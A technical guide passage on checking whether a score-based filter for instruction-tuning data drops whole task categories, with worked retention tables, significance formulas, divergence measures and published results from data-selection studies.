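measured retention = p × true retention + (1 − p) × retention of the wrongly labelled examples

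where p is the label's precision, the fraction of examples with that label that really belong to the category. Here p is 718/1,744, or 0.41, so the gap between code and everything else looks only 41% as large as it is. A developer who has estimated p by hand can solve the equation for the true rate.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, GPT-5-mini's labels for the purpose of a conversation agreed well with human labels (kappa = 0.82). But its label for conversations in which users express feelings or personal circumstances had a precision of 0.35, so the measured share of such conversations is only an upper bound.

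Missed examples do less harm if the misses are random. If the labeller overlooked a random 30% of the code examples, about 11.8% of the remaining 503 would still survive the filter, with some extra noise. A strict labeller is therefore usually safer than a generous one for a rare category. But a search that finds only requests naming a programming language misses examples systematically, so it can't show what happened to the others.

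### Choosing the categories

Categories that are too broad hide losses. *Organize the Web* puts mathematics under science and technology, which may suit web pages but would make a loss of mathematics hard to see. Categories that are too narrow are hard to apply consistently. In *NodeSyn* (2026), experts largely agreed on the top two levels of a topic hierarchy but disagreed significantly on the third. Narrow categories may also contain too few examples for reliable counts. At Alpaca's retention rate of 17.75%, a category needs about 170 examples in the pool before a one-third drop in its share can be distinguished from chance.

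A list of 10 to 30 broad categories, each with finer labels, is a reasonable compromise. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) use 26 broad labels and more than 15,000 narrow ones in *Infinity Instruct*. Counting examples by broad label shows which categories shrink, and the narrow labels help show what those categories have lost. Response length, language and format, such as JSON or a single word, belong in separate columns. A program can fill in most of these without a language model.

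Two people should try the list of tasks on the same examples before a model applies it to the pool. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a classifier sorted contributions to a discussion into five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Two human checkers could also choose "none", an option the classifier didn't have. Even after the researchers excluded the items marked "none", the checkers' agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.23. The researchers blamed the categories, since an automatic labeller can't be more reliable than the scheme it applies. A "none" option is still useful, and *Agentic Clustering* (2026) includes one. If many examples are marked "none", the list probably lacks a category.

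Reading a random sample is another way to find gaps in the list of labels. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) had two researchers check 200 items against a list of 15 labels, and they found that ten more were needed. A second round found none. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) used batches of 50 and treated its list as complete after two batches in a row added nothing.

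Neither rule is reliable for rare tasks. A task that makes up one example in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 200. Developers should also list the tasks the model must perform, such as returning valid JSON, refusing dangerous requests or answering in Welsh. They can search the pool for each task, using keywords or similarity to a few sample requests, and record how many examples they find. If a task has no examples, the developer needs new data, however the filter is set.

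### Examples with several labels

Many requests fit more than one category. The main pool that Lu and colleagues used averages 4.48 tags per example. If an example counts once under every tag, the shares add up to far more than 100%. It is simpler to give each example one main label for calculating shares, and to record other features, such as "contains code", as yes or no. Retention rates can be calculated for both.

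Written rules should settle the common conflicts between task labels. For example, a word problem that asks for a Python program could count as code because the response has to be a program. The prompt in *Organize the Web* includes rules of this kind and five worked examples of difficult cases.

For conversations, Mirza and colleagues label each turn, then give the whole conversation either its most frequent label or the first one. A ten-turn chat with two turns of code might then not be labelled as code, but a "contains code" column would still record the code.

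### Checking the labels by hand

A random sample can make a labeller look better than it is. A hundred random Alpaca examples would contain only one or two with code, so a labeller that never used the code label would still be right on about 98 or 99 of them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) avoided this problem by balancing its sample of 100 messages across tasks and labels. Its classifier agreed only weakly with the human majority, with a kappa between 0.20 and 0.40 depending on the task.

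The sample should therefore include a fixed number of examples from each category. In *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health questions, an expert checked ten examples of every label. Ten examples can expose a useless label, but they are too few to correct a count. If nine of the ten are right, the true precision could be from about 60% to 98%. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) compared 100 messages per category. If 90 of 100 are right, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%.

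In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), GPT-4o labelled conversations correctly 76.8% of the time on average. The human annotators agreed with each other only 83.8% of the time, which makes GPT-4o's error rate less worrying.

The people checking labels shouldn't know the quality scores, which could sway their decisions on borderline cases. They should also look for examples that a label missed, because a sample of examples labelled as code won't include code requests labelled as something else. A good place to start is where two labelling methods disagree, such as on requests that mention SQL but that the classifier has labelled as writing.

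## Counting what was kept and what was lost

Once every example in the pool has a task label, checking coverage is mostly arithmetic. The developer counts each category before and after filtering, works out whether chance could explain the shortfalls, and reads some of what the filter dropped. These checks take far fewer resources than a training run, so it makes sense to do them first.

The same invented pool is used throughout. It has 100,000 examples of chat, rewriting, mathematics, code and one niche task (turning invoices into JSON records). A grader scores every example, and the developer keeps the 10,000 with the highest scores.

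### The retention table

1. Count the examples in each category of the pool, and check that the counts add up to the whole.
2. Multiply each count by the fraction of the pool that the filter keeps, here 10%. The result is the number that a random draw of the same size would be expected to contain.
3. Count the examples that the filter kept in each category.
4. Calculate each category's retention rate and representation ratio.

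| Category | In the pool | Expected from a random draw | In the selected subset | Retention rate | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60,000 (60%) | 6,000 | 7,500 (75%) | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| Rewriting | 20,000 (20%) | 2,000 | 1,800 (18%) | 9.0% | 0.90 |
| Mathematics | 10,000 (10%) | 1,000 | 500 (5%) | 5.0% | 0.50 |
| Code | 8,000 (8%) | 800 | 190 (1.9%) | 2.4% | 0.24 |
| Niche task | 2,000 (2%) | 200 | 10 (0.1%) | 0.5% | 0.05 |
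| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0% | 1.00 |

Comparing the actual counts with those expected from a random cut separates the effect of shrinking the dataset from the effect of how the grader scores different tasks. The filter dropped 7,810 code examples, while a random cut would have dropped about 7,200. The filter dropped the additional 610 or so because code scored lower than the rest of the pool.

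Based on the retention rates, a chat example was 25 times as likely to be kept as an invoice example.

The representation ratio is the easiest column to scan for losses, but it understates gains in large categories. Chat makes up 60% of the pool, so its ratio could not exceed 1.67 even if the subset were all chat. Its ratio of 1.25 represents 1,500 extra examples, the same number the other four categories lost in total.

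A ratio of 1 means the filter preserved the pool's mix, which may not be the best mix for the model. In *Organize the Web*, the best mixture of web pages found for MMLU was 26.3% science and technology, compared with 2.3% for HellaSwag and 4.1% in the original corpus. A low ratio is therefore a reason to ask whether the model needs the category, and the answer will differ between spam and code.

Many developers also remove duplicates, overlong examples and test questions before grading. They should count the remaining examples after each stage, or they may attribute to the grader losses that an earlier step caused. They should also count separately the examples for which the grader returned no readable score, because a program may drop them without warning.

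### A published table with nine categories

Researchers rarely publish such a table for instruction data. *Support or Magnitude?* (Le, 2026) includes one for six ways of choosing 30,000 examples from about 100,000 in the Tülu 3 mixture. Le sorted the examples into nine categories by source dataset and calculated the same ratio, calling it "enrichment".

Two of the six methods are Le's own. Both trace how much each of a model's internal channels contributes to predicting an example's text. Effective relevance support (ERS) measures how many channels contribute, and positive relevance magnitude (PRM) measures how strongly they do so on average. Neither rates quality, but both are single-score filters. These are the ratios when Qwen2-1.5B supplied the scores:

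| Category | Random | ERS | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.00 | 1.82 | 0.77 |
| Coding | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.06 |
| Instruction following | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| General chat | 1.01 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| General multitask | 1.01 | 1.29 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual | 0.99 | 0.76 | 2.13 |
| Safety and refusals | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
| Scientific literature | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Table understanding | 0.95 | 3.05 | 0.37 |

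ERS removed nearly all the safety data, the second-largest category in the pool. The ratio for safety was 0.02 and ERS kept 30% of the pool, so fewer than 1% of the safety examples survived. Yet ERS had the best average rank of the six methods over three models and five tests, at 2.27 against 2.73 for random selection. The tests cover science questions, everyday knowledge, school mathematics, checkable instructions and pronoun puzzles. None of them measures whether the model still refuses dangerous requests or how well it writes code, and ERS cut code's share of the data by almost half.

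A count made with one scoring model may not hold for another, so a developer who changes the scoring model should count again. In the table, the ERS selections made with the two Qwen2 models shared 53% of their examples. Selections made with a Qwen2 model and with Llama-3.2-1B shared only 31% to 35%, close to the 30% or so that two random draws of this size would share.

### Whether chance could explain a shortfall

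Even a random draw rarely matches the expected counts exactly. Let N be the size of the pool, n the size of the subset and K the number of examples that a category has in the pool. If every example is equally likely to survive, the category's count in the subset has the following mean and standard error:

expected count = n × K / N

standard error = √( n × (K/N) × (1 − K/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

The standard error is the typical distance between a random draw's count and the expected count. The last factor corrects for drawing without replacement, which makes the count vary less when the filter keeps much of the pool.

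Alpaca has 52,002 examples (N), of which 718 are code (K). Chen and colleagues selected 9,229 examples (n). A random selection of that size would contain 127.4 code examples on average, with a standard error of 10.2. They found 85 in their subset, which is about 42 fewer than expected, or 4.2 standard errors. A random selection would fall that far short less than once in 50,000 tries.

The table sets this result beside the four categories that lost ground in the invented pool.

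| Category | Shortfall | Standard error | Shortfall in standard errors | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 200 | 37.9 | 5.3 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 28.5 | 17.6 | 0.50 |
| Code | 610 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 0.24 |
| Niche task | 190 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| Code in Alpaca | 42 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 0.67 |

Chance explains none of these shortfalls, but the number of standard errors doesn't measure how bad they are. Rewriting lost a tenth of its share and code in Alpaca lost a third, yet the result for rewriting is more standard errors from chance because the category is much larger. In a pool of millions, almost any difference will be statistically significant. A developer can use the significance test to decide which gaps to ignore, then use the ratio and the counts to judge whether the remaining gaps matter.

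A developer who tests many categories should expect some false alarms. With 20 categories and no bias, the chance that at least one falls more than two standard errors from its expected count is about 60%. At three standard errors the chance is about 5%, so three is a better cutoff for a long list.

The formula also assumes that the filter keeps or drops each example independently, which isn't true of near-copies. Suppose the 2,000 invoice examples come from 100 templates with 20 variants each, and the grader gives all variants of a template the same score. The filter has then made 100 independent decisions instead of 2,000. The standard error grows by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, so the shortfall is 3.2 standard errors instead of 14.3. That is still unlikely to be chance, but a smaller shortfall might no longer be distinguishable from chance.

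The bell curve behind these cutoffs is a poor approximation for small categories. If the expected count is below about ten, it is safer to calculate the exact probability from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement and is available in most statistics software. Another option is to shuffle the category labels thousands of times and record how often the count is at or below the real one.

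### Why the number of examples matters too

Retention rates and ratios don't show how many examples of a task are left. They would be the same if every number in the invented pool were 100 times larger, but the subset would then have 1,000 invoice examples instead of ten, which might be enough to teach the task.

With 128 examples per model update and three passes over the subset, training takes about 234 updates, and at most 30 of them include any of the ten invoice examples. If the invoice responses average 20 tokens and the others average 250, the invoice examples supply about 0.008% of the tokens that count toward the loss. Developers should therefore count response tokens as well as examples when response length differs greatly between categories.

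Even an unbiased cut would keep only about 200 examples here, which might be too few, as with code in Alpaca. How many are enough depends on the task and on what the model learned in pretraining. As a rough guide, formatting errors in the runs by Raghavendra and colleagues levelled off after about 100 examples while reasoning kept improving, so ten examples may not be enough to teach even the layout of an invoice record.

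There is no standard threshold for when to act. A reasonable starting rule is to investigate any category with a ratio below 0.8 and a shortfall of more than three standard errors, as well as any required task with fewer than 100 examples left, whatever its ratio. In the invented pool, this rule flags mathematics, code and the niche task, but not rewriting. It would also have flagged code in Alpaca.

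### Summing up the change in one number

A developer comparing dozens of thresholds or graders may want one figure for each instead of a table. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Let P(c) be category c's share of the pool and Q(c) its share of the selected subset. The calculation first averages the two distributions, then measures how far each one lies from the average:

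M(c) = (P(c) + Q(c)) / 2

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(c) × ln( P(c) / M(c) ), summed over all categories

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Averaging the two distributions first keeps the result finite even when a category is missing from the subset. With natural logarithms, JSD is measured in nats and runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to ln 2 (about 0.693), when the two sets have no category in common.

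For the niche task, P is 0.02, Q is 0.001 and M is 0.0105, so its contribution is

½ × [0.02 × ln(0.02/0.0105) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0105)] = 0.0053

Code contributes 0.0101 nats, mathematics and chat 0.0042 each, and rewriting 0.0003. The filter removed 99.5% of the niche task and nearly 98% of the code, but the total is about 0.024 nats, or 3.5% of the maximum, which makes the change look minor.

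The figure is small because each category counts roughly in proportion to its share. If a category with share p disappears, its term is (p/2) × ln 2, which is 0.0069 for a share of 2%. If the filter had removed the same 1,990 invoice examples but treated the other four categories evenly, the divergence would have been 0.005. A subset with 50% chat, 30% rewriting and everything else at its original share would score 0.007. Judged by divergence alone, the subset that had lost nearly all its invoice examples would be the better one.

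Correlation can hide even more. In *STaD* (2026), a study of gaps in models' skills, researchers filtered three sets of test questions, grouped the questions into 40 clusters and correlated the clusters' shares before and after filtering. For Math-Hard, which shrank from 1,324 questions to 773, the correlation was 0.675, and the researchers concluded that the filtering was unbiased. The same calculation on the invented pool gives 0.996, because chat dominates both sets of shares. The model tested in *STaD* answered 46% of the retained Math-Hard questions correctly, and the published counts imply only about 23% for those removed. The researchers suggest that the removed questions were ambiguous or noisy, but those questions may have been harder instead.

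Total variation is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For the invented pool it is 0.15, so the developer would have to swap 15% of the subset, or 1,500 examples, to restore the original mix. Total variation, too, gives little weight to small categories.

Divergence figures from different sources may not be comparable. Some software uses base-2 logarithms, which put the maximum at 1, and the Python library SciPy returns the square root, which turns 0.024 into 0.155. The divergence also depends on the number of groups. A random draw of 10,000 from the invented pool would score about 0.00005 over five categories, but roughly 0.011 over 1,000 clusters of equal size, because chance slightly changes each small cluster's share. To interpret a divergence, the developer therefore needs to compare it with the divergences of a few random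 subsets of the same size, calculated over the same groups.

### Whether divergence predicts accuracy

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) provide the most direct evidence that this kind of divergence is related to the trained model's performance. They used five existing measures of how difficult an example is for a model and kept the most difficult examples by each measure.

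| Score | What it measures | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How poorly the model predicts the text | Highest |
| Confidence | The probability the model gives the correct response, averaged over training | Lowest |
| Variability | How much that probability changes during training | Highest |
| Variance of gradients | How much the influence of the input words on the output changes during training | Highest |
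| Pointwise V-usable information | How much the input helps the model predict the response | Lowest |

They tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of CommonsenseQA, CosmosQA and Social IQa, which are sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best method. Most methods stopped improving by the time they used half the data, so the question sets contained a lot of repetition.

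Pandia and colleagues suspected that the hardest examples came from a narrow part of each dataset. To check, they used the untuned model to turn every example into a vector, clustered the vectors and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the full data and each selection. They averaged the divergence over ten random starts and over different numbers of clusters, from two up to the size of the selection. Random selections had the lowest divergence at every size.

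They then calculated the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy. A value of −1 would mean that a selection with higher divergence always had lower accuracy. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the values ranged from −0.71 (Llama on CommonsenseQA) to −0.90 (OLMo on Social IQa).

Those values probably overstate the importance of coverage, because each one combines selections of different sizes. A selection of 75% of the data must resemble the whole more closely than most selections of 1%, and it gives the model far more to learn from. Size alone could therefore produce a strong negative correlation. Correlations among selections of equal size would be better evidence. Pandia and colleagues leave causation to later work.

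They also built a selection method based only on coverage. It makes as many clusters as there are examples to select and picks one at random from each. On the three question sets, it performed about as well as random selection and improved more steadily as the selection grew. Picking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster instead did not improve results, and sometimes made them worse in small selections.

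#### The Tülu 3 results

In the most relevant experiment for instruction tuning, Pandia and colleagues selected between 1% and 25% of 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, which covers many kinds of task. They tuned OLMo 2 7B on each selection and tested it on academic knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) and Python programming (HumanEval). On HumanEval, a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts passed. These are the results for the smallest and largest selections, of 500 and 12,500 examples.

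| Selection | MMLU, 1% | MMLU, 25% | BIG-Bench Hard, 1% | BIG-Bench Hard, 25% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of gradients | 61.0 | 61.2 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Variability | 61.6 | 61.9 | 7.5 | 47.9 | 14.9 | 30.6 |
| Perplexity | 61.6 | 61.7 | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Confidence | 61.7 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| Random | 60.9 | 61.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
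| Coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |

Training on all 50,000 examples gave 62.2 on MMLU, 48.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and 45.9 on HumanEval.

MMLU scores varied little. They span 1.4 points at 25% of the data, and at 1% the perplexity selection looks slightly better than the random one. But the 1% perplexity model scored 11.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on HumanEval, while the random model scored 47.4 and 30.8. A developer who ran only MMLU would have missed how badly the model was damaged. With 5% of the data, the perplexity selection's BIG-Bench Hard score recovered to 47.2. This quick recovery suggests that the 1% selection had disrupted the form of the model's answers more than its ability to reason.

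At 25%, HumanEval is the only test that clearly separates the methods. All four difficulty scores trail random selection by at least five points. Going from 500 to 12,500 examples chosen by variance of gradients added 1.8 points, or about three problems out of 164. The same increase added 6.7 points for random selection and 9.7 for coverage. The larger difficulty-based selections seem to have included little that helped with programming, but Pandia and colleagues don't report how many code examples each selection contained.

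The advantage of coverage over random selection is less certain. The gap of 2.7 points at 25% of the data is about four problems, and random selection's score changed by more than that between smaller data sizes, from 36.5 at 5% to 31.1 at 10% and back to 36.4 at 15%. At 5%, random selection beat coverage by 4.7 points, and at 10% all four difficulty scores were slightly ahead of random selection.

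The coverage method also doesn't reproduce the pool's mix. It takes one example from each cluster, so a cluster of three examples gets as much weight as a cluster of 300. Its good results may therefore come from evening out the mix rather than from low divergence. The published correlations cover only the three question sets.

The study is a good reason to compare any filter with a random baseline and to test code separately. But it doesn't show that low cluster divergence makes a grader's selection safe, because none of the five scores comes from a grader. A grader that gives long answers higher scores might keep every topic but drop the short responses within each one. Clusters made from a model's vectors tend to follow topics more than formats, so the divergence could stay low despite that loss.

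### Reading what the filter dropped

The next step is to read some of the dropped examples in each category whose share of the data fell. Fifty per category is manageable. The sample should be random, because examples just below the threshold will look better than the rest. The regrading test described earlier, with hidden scores and a matching sample of kept examples, can then help identify the cause.

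A small sample can leave a lot of uncertainty. If someone reads 50 of the 7,810 dropped code examples in the invented pool and finds that none works, the true share of working programs could still be as high as about 6%. That would be nearly 470 programs, more than twice as many as the filter kept. If 25 of the 50 work, the filter probably dropped between 2,800 and 5,000 working programs, and it needs changing whatever the exact number is.

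Counts by source can also show which removed examples to read first. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists the original, removed and final counts for each source of instruction data. Its filter removed training examples that matched test questions, not low-quality ones, but such a table is just as useful for a quality filter. Many sources lost nothing, while one multilingual source lost 60,367 of its 346,751 examples, or 17.41%. Anyone checking that filter should start with the examples removed from this source, which couldn't have been identified from the total alone.

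Clustering the dropped examples can reveal losses that no category covers. C4, a large collection of web text, excludes any page containing a word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) clustered the excluded pages by topic, then checked whether the blocklist disproportionately removed pages that mention minority identities or use non-white dialects of English. The list was meant to remove offensive language, so a count of offensive pages would not have answered that question.

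Running several filters on the same pool also helps. *AboutMe* (2024) applied ten quality and language filters to websites whose owners had described themselves, and compared whose pages each filter removed. The model-based quality filters favoured certain topics and so removed text from different occupations at different rates. For instruction data, if one grader removed much of a category and another did not, that would suggest a quirk of the first grader, though two graders can also share a bias.

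### What to record with the dataset

People who use a filtered dataset later can't reconstruct these counts from the selected subset alone. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), an influential proposal for documenting data, asks creators whether they removed any examples, whether they saved the raw data and whether the filtering software is available. It advises them to read the questions before they start processing and answer them afterward. For a dataset filtered by a grader, useful answers would include:

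- the grader's exact version, the full rating prompt, the threshold and the rule for breaking ties
- the list of categories, the labelling method and its estimated precision for each category
- the retention table, with counts for the pool and the subset, and the same table for a random baseline
- the score and label of every example, including those that the filter dropped
- how many dropped examples someone read in each category, and how many were sound
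- any required task that has few or no examples left

Recording the reason for each exclusion also helps, especially when several steps removed data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two training sets of software tasks and accounts for all 198 tasks that appear only in the first. An audit had removed 156 of them from the second set's candidates, and the audit of another 30 was unfinished when the researchers drew the sample. Eleven had become so easy after repairs that the model solved them on all eight attempts, and one was missing for some other reason. The researchers recorded only the first reason that applied to each task, so the counts add up to the total.

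## Testing the trained model on what the grader did not score

Counts show which examples a filter removed, but not whether removing them made the trained model worse. Finding out takes several training runs and a test for each kind of task. The model may be no worse at a task whose examples were removed, because it already had the skill before tuning or learned it from other examples.

### Why a model may not miss the lost examples

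In *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tuned two sizes of LLaMA-2 on samples of 20,000 examples from three datasets, alone and in combination. The datasets were Alpaca, CodeAlpaca (programming tasks) and P3 (older language tests, such as classification, rewritten as instructions). The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved in one attempt.

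| Tuning data | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| Alpaca | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| CodeAlpaca | 16.2 | 17.9 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| P3 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| P3 and CodeAlpaca | 16.8 | 18.2 |

Removing code from Alpaca did not lower the HumanEval score in the AlpaGasus study. This may be because tuning on Alpaca had not raised the score above the untuned model's, so there was little gain to lose. Even 20,000 programming examples added only about 2.5 points.

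The P3 rows show that tuning can also suppress a skill the model already had. The untuned 13B model could produce working programs, but after tuning on P3 alone it almost never did. Adding CodeAlpaca restored the score. The examples that remain after filtering can have the same effect, so a developer should also test the untuned model, which requires no extra training.

Tuning on unfiltered data can also harm a strong model. In *PriFT* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered the HumanEval+ score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 14.64 points, and none of the other tuning methods improved on the original model. Someone who tested only a model tuned on filtered data might blame the filter for a drop like this.

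Related examples sometimes make up for missing ones. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) tested models on working out the types of values in a program. Tuning on mathematics consistently improved the results, while tuning on code sometimes made them worse. But mathematics can't replace code altogether. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) removed code from a training mixture while keeping the number of tokens fixed, and programming ability fell markedly. Mathematics scores rose, so an average over both subjects could have hidden the loss.

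### How much code and mathematics tuning needs

Recent models use very different amounts of tuning data. The best mixture in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) had 150,000 examples, including 44,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in code. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a tuning set of about 8.3 million examples, including 3.5 million in mathematics and 3.2 million in code. Developers chose these amounts, which may be larger than necessary.

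The amount of data needed depends on how hard the problems are. Wang and colleagues found that HumanEval scores levelled off above about 10,000 examples of each type. Competition problems seem to need far more. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tuned Qwen-2.5 base models on 3.2 million mathematics examples or 2.6 million programming examples. The 1.5B model's score rose from under 10% to 90.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from under 2% to 49.2% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming.

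They also trained models of the same design on the same examples without pretraining. A 14B model trained this way scored 51% on LiveCodeBench, and such models generally trailed their pretrained counterparts by only 8 to 20 points. Much of the measured skill on problems like these can therefore come from the tuning data, and a developer shouldn't assume that the base model will supply it. The experiment used millions of examples in a single subject, so it doesn't establish a minimum for a mixed set of 10,000.

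The kind of example matters as well as the number. In *NebulaExp-8B*, mathematics improved with examples that were high in both entropy (the model was unsure what came next) and instruction-following difficulty (IFD), while code improved with examples that were low in both. Ranking the whole pool by either measure would therefore favour one subject at the expense of the other.

### Four training sets and a fifth

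A random baseline separates the effect of the score from the effect of having less data, but the score changes both the mix of tasks and which examples are kept within each task. Four training sets can separate the effects of data size, task mix and example choice. Here are those four sets for the invented pool of 100,000 examples, plus a fifth that restores the lost code.

| Training set | Examples | Code examples |
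|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 100,000 | 8,000 |
| Score-selected | 10,000 | 190 |
| Random | 10,000 | about 800 |
| Score-selected in the pool's proportions | 10,000 | 800 |
| Score-selected with code restored | 10,000 | 800 |

The developer builds the proportional set from the top-scoring 10% of each category instead of the top 10% of the whole pool. For the last set, the developer starts with the ordinary score-selected set, adds the 610 highest-scoring code examples that the filter dropped, and removes 610 chat examples at random. The last two sets then contain the same code examples, but only the proportional set also restores mathematics, rewriting and invoices.

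| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Random against full pool | Having less data |
| Proportional against random | Choosing higher-scoring examples within each category |
| Score-selected against proportional | Letting the score change the mix of tasks |
| Code restored against score-selected | Losing code in particular |

Let F, S, R and P be the scores on one test after training on the full pool, the score-selected set, the random set and the proportional set. The total effect of filtering is the sum of the first three comparisons:

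S − F = (R − F) + (P − R) + (S − P)

Suppose that on a programming test F is 40, R is 34, P is 36 and S is 27. Filtering lowered the score by 13 points. Having less data lowered it by 6 and the change in the mix by 9, while choosing higher-scoring examples within categories raised it by 2. The filter selected useful code but kept too little of it. If a model trained with the code restored scores 35, the missing code explains most of the 9 points, but if the score stays at 27, the cause is elsewhere in the mix. If most of the loss had come from having less data, the remedy would be a larger subset or extra code.

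Only the selected data should differ between the models being compared. *OnceSelect* (2026), a study of data selection for models that handle images and text, fixes the starting model, optimiser, training settings, random seed and evaluation code. It also includes a baseline that selects the longest examples, to check whether a method's gains come only from giving the model more text. That baseline is worth adding whenever a grader tends to give long answers higher scores.

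As in the AlpaGasus study, training for the same number of passes gives the full-pool model more updates, in this case ten times as many as the random-set model. Comparing the two therefore measures the effect of less training as well as less data, and settings that suit one run may not suit the other.

### Choosing the tests

Each category that matters needs its own test, including categories too rare to affect an average. Where possible, a program should mark the answers. It can run code against test cases, compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known value, or check every field of a JSON record. Chat judges are still useful for advice and creative writing, which have no single right answer.

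Public benchmarks probably don't cover a niche task such as turning invoices into JSON. The developer can set aside a few hundred examples of it before filtering, correct their answers by hand and keep them out of all five training sets. Other examples made from the same templates also have to stay out, or the test will partly measure memorization.

A test also has to leave room for scores to change. *TailSFT* (2026), a study of a new tuning method, uses tests that current models have not saturated, including the hardest level of MATH-500 and four kinds of programming test. Its results illustrate why developers should choose the measure in advance. The method raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts in 15 of 18 pairings of a dataset with a test, but the results for a single attempt were mixed.

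Chat tests scored by a judge can rank filters differently from tests with checkable answers. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared scores on AlpacaEval with those on IF-Eval, which a program marks. The two were weakly correlated for small training sets and almost negatively correlated for the largest. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that the selection method IFD beat DEITA, which combines quality scores with a check for near-copies, on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on BIG-Bench Hard.

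### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark contains only a sample of the problems that it could have contained. If a model solves a fraction p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 12% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 164), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 17%. The table gives the standard error for other typical scores.

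| Test | Problems | Score | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year's contest | 30 | 40% | 8.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 12% | 2.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 70% | 3.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 75% | 1.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 60% | 1.3 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 50% | 0.4 |

Halving the error takes four times as many problems. If two models had taken separate tests of the same size, the error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.4 times the error of one score. For two models scoring near 12% on HumanEval, that is 3.6 points, so a gap of less than about 7 points could be due to chance.

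Models usually take the same test, though, and a **paired comparison** makes use of this. Problems that both models solve, or that both fail, say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number that only the first model solves and c the number that only the second solves. Then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose that one model solves 100 of 164 problems and another solves 88, with 80 in common. Then only the first model solves 20 of the problems (b), only the second solves 8 (c), and the scores differ by 7.3 percentage points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 5.4 points, so the gap could well be chance. Accounting for the fact that both models attempted the same problems reduces the standard error to 3.2 points. A fair coin tossed 28 times would give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 only about 4% of the time.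 The paired calculation needs each model's result on every problem. Most papers don't publish these results, so developers should save their own.

Neither formula accounts for the variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data can differ because the examples were in a different order, and two random subsets also contain different examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) drew five random subsets of 10,000 examples from each of two large pools and tuned two models on each subset. For a given model and pool, HumanEval scores varied by 5 to 8 points. Llama3-8B had the widest range, from 43.9% to 51.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

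With that much variation, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, or 2.0 with five runs each. Pandia and colleagues used three runs per setting for their difficulty scores. Each repeat of the random baseline draws a new subset, while repeats on the score-selected set change only the training seed. In the invented example, three runs on each of the four smaller sets process 120,000 examples per pass, only slightly more than one run on the full pool.

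Some losses, such as the collapse on SQuAD that Ivison and colleagues found, are too large for any of this to matter.

### An average that hides a loss

The filtering trial in *ZGCM-1* included a middle level between minimal processing and the strictest checks. At this level, the team removed only the examples its evaluator marked for review or deletion.

| Test | Minimal (2.08 million) | Broad (1.833 million) | Strict (1.145 million) |
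|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 72.64 | 71.20 | 71.94 |
| MATH-500 | 74.12 | 77.63 | 75.43 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 58.49 | 65.08 | 68.59 |
| MMLU | 72.63 | 70.60 | 71.50 |
| HumanEval+ | 73.78 | 65.00 | 67.56 |
| MBPP+ | 55.03 | 58.36 | 57.94 |
| Mean | 67.78 | 67.98 | 68.83 |

Moving from broad to strict filtering raised the mean from 67.98 to 68.83 and HumanEval+ from 65.00 to 67.56, but lowered MATH-500 from 77.63 to 75.43. Someone who checked only the mean and HumanEval+ would miss the drop in mathematics.

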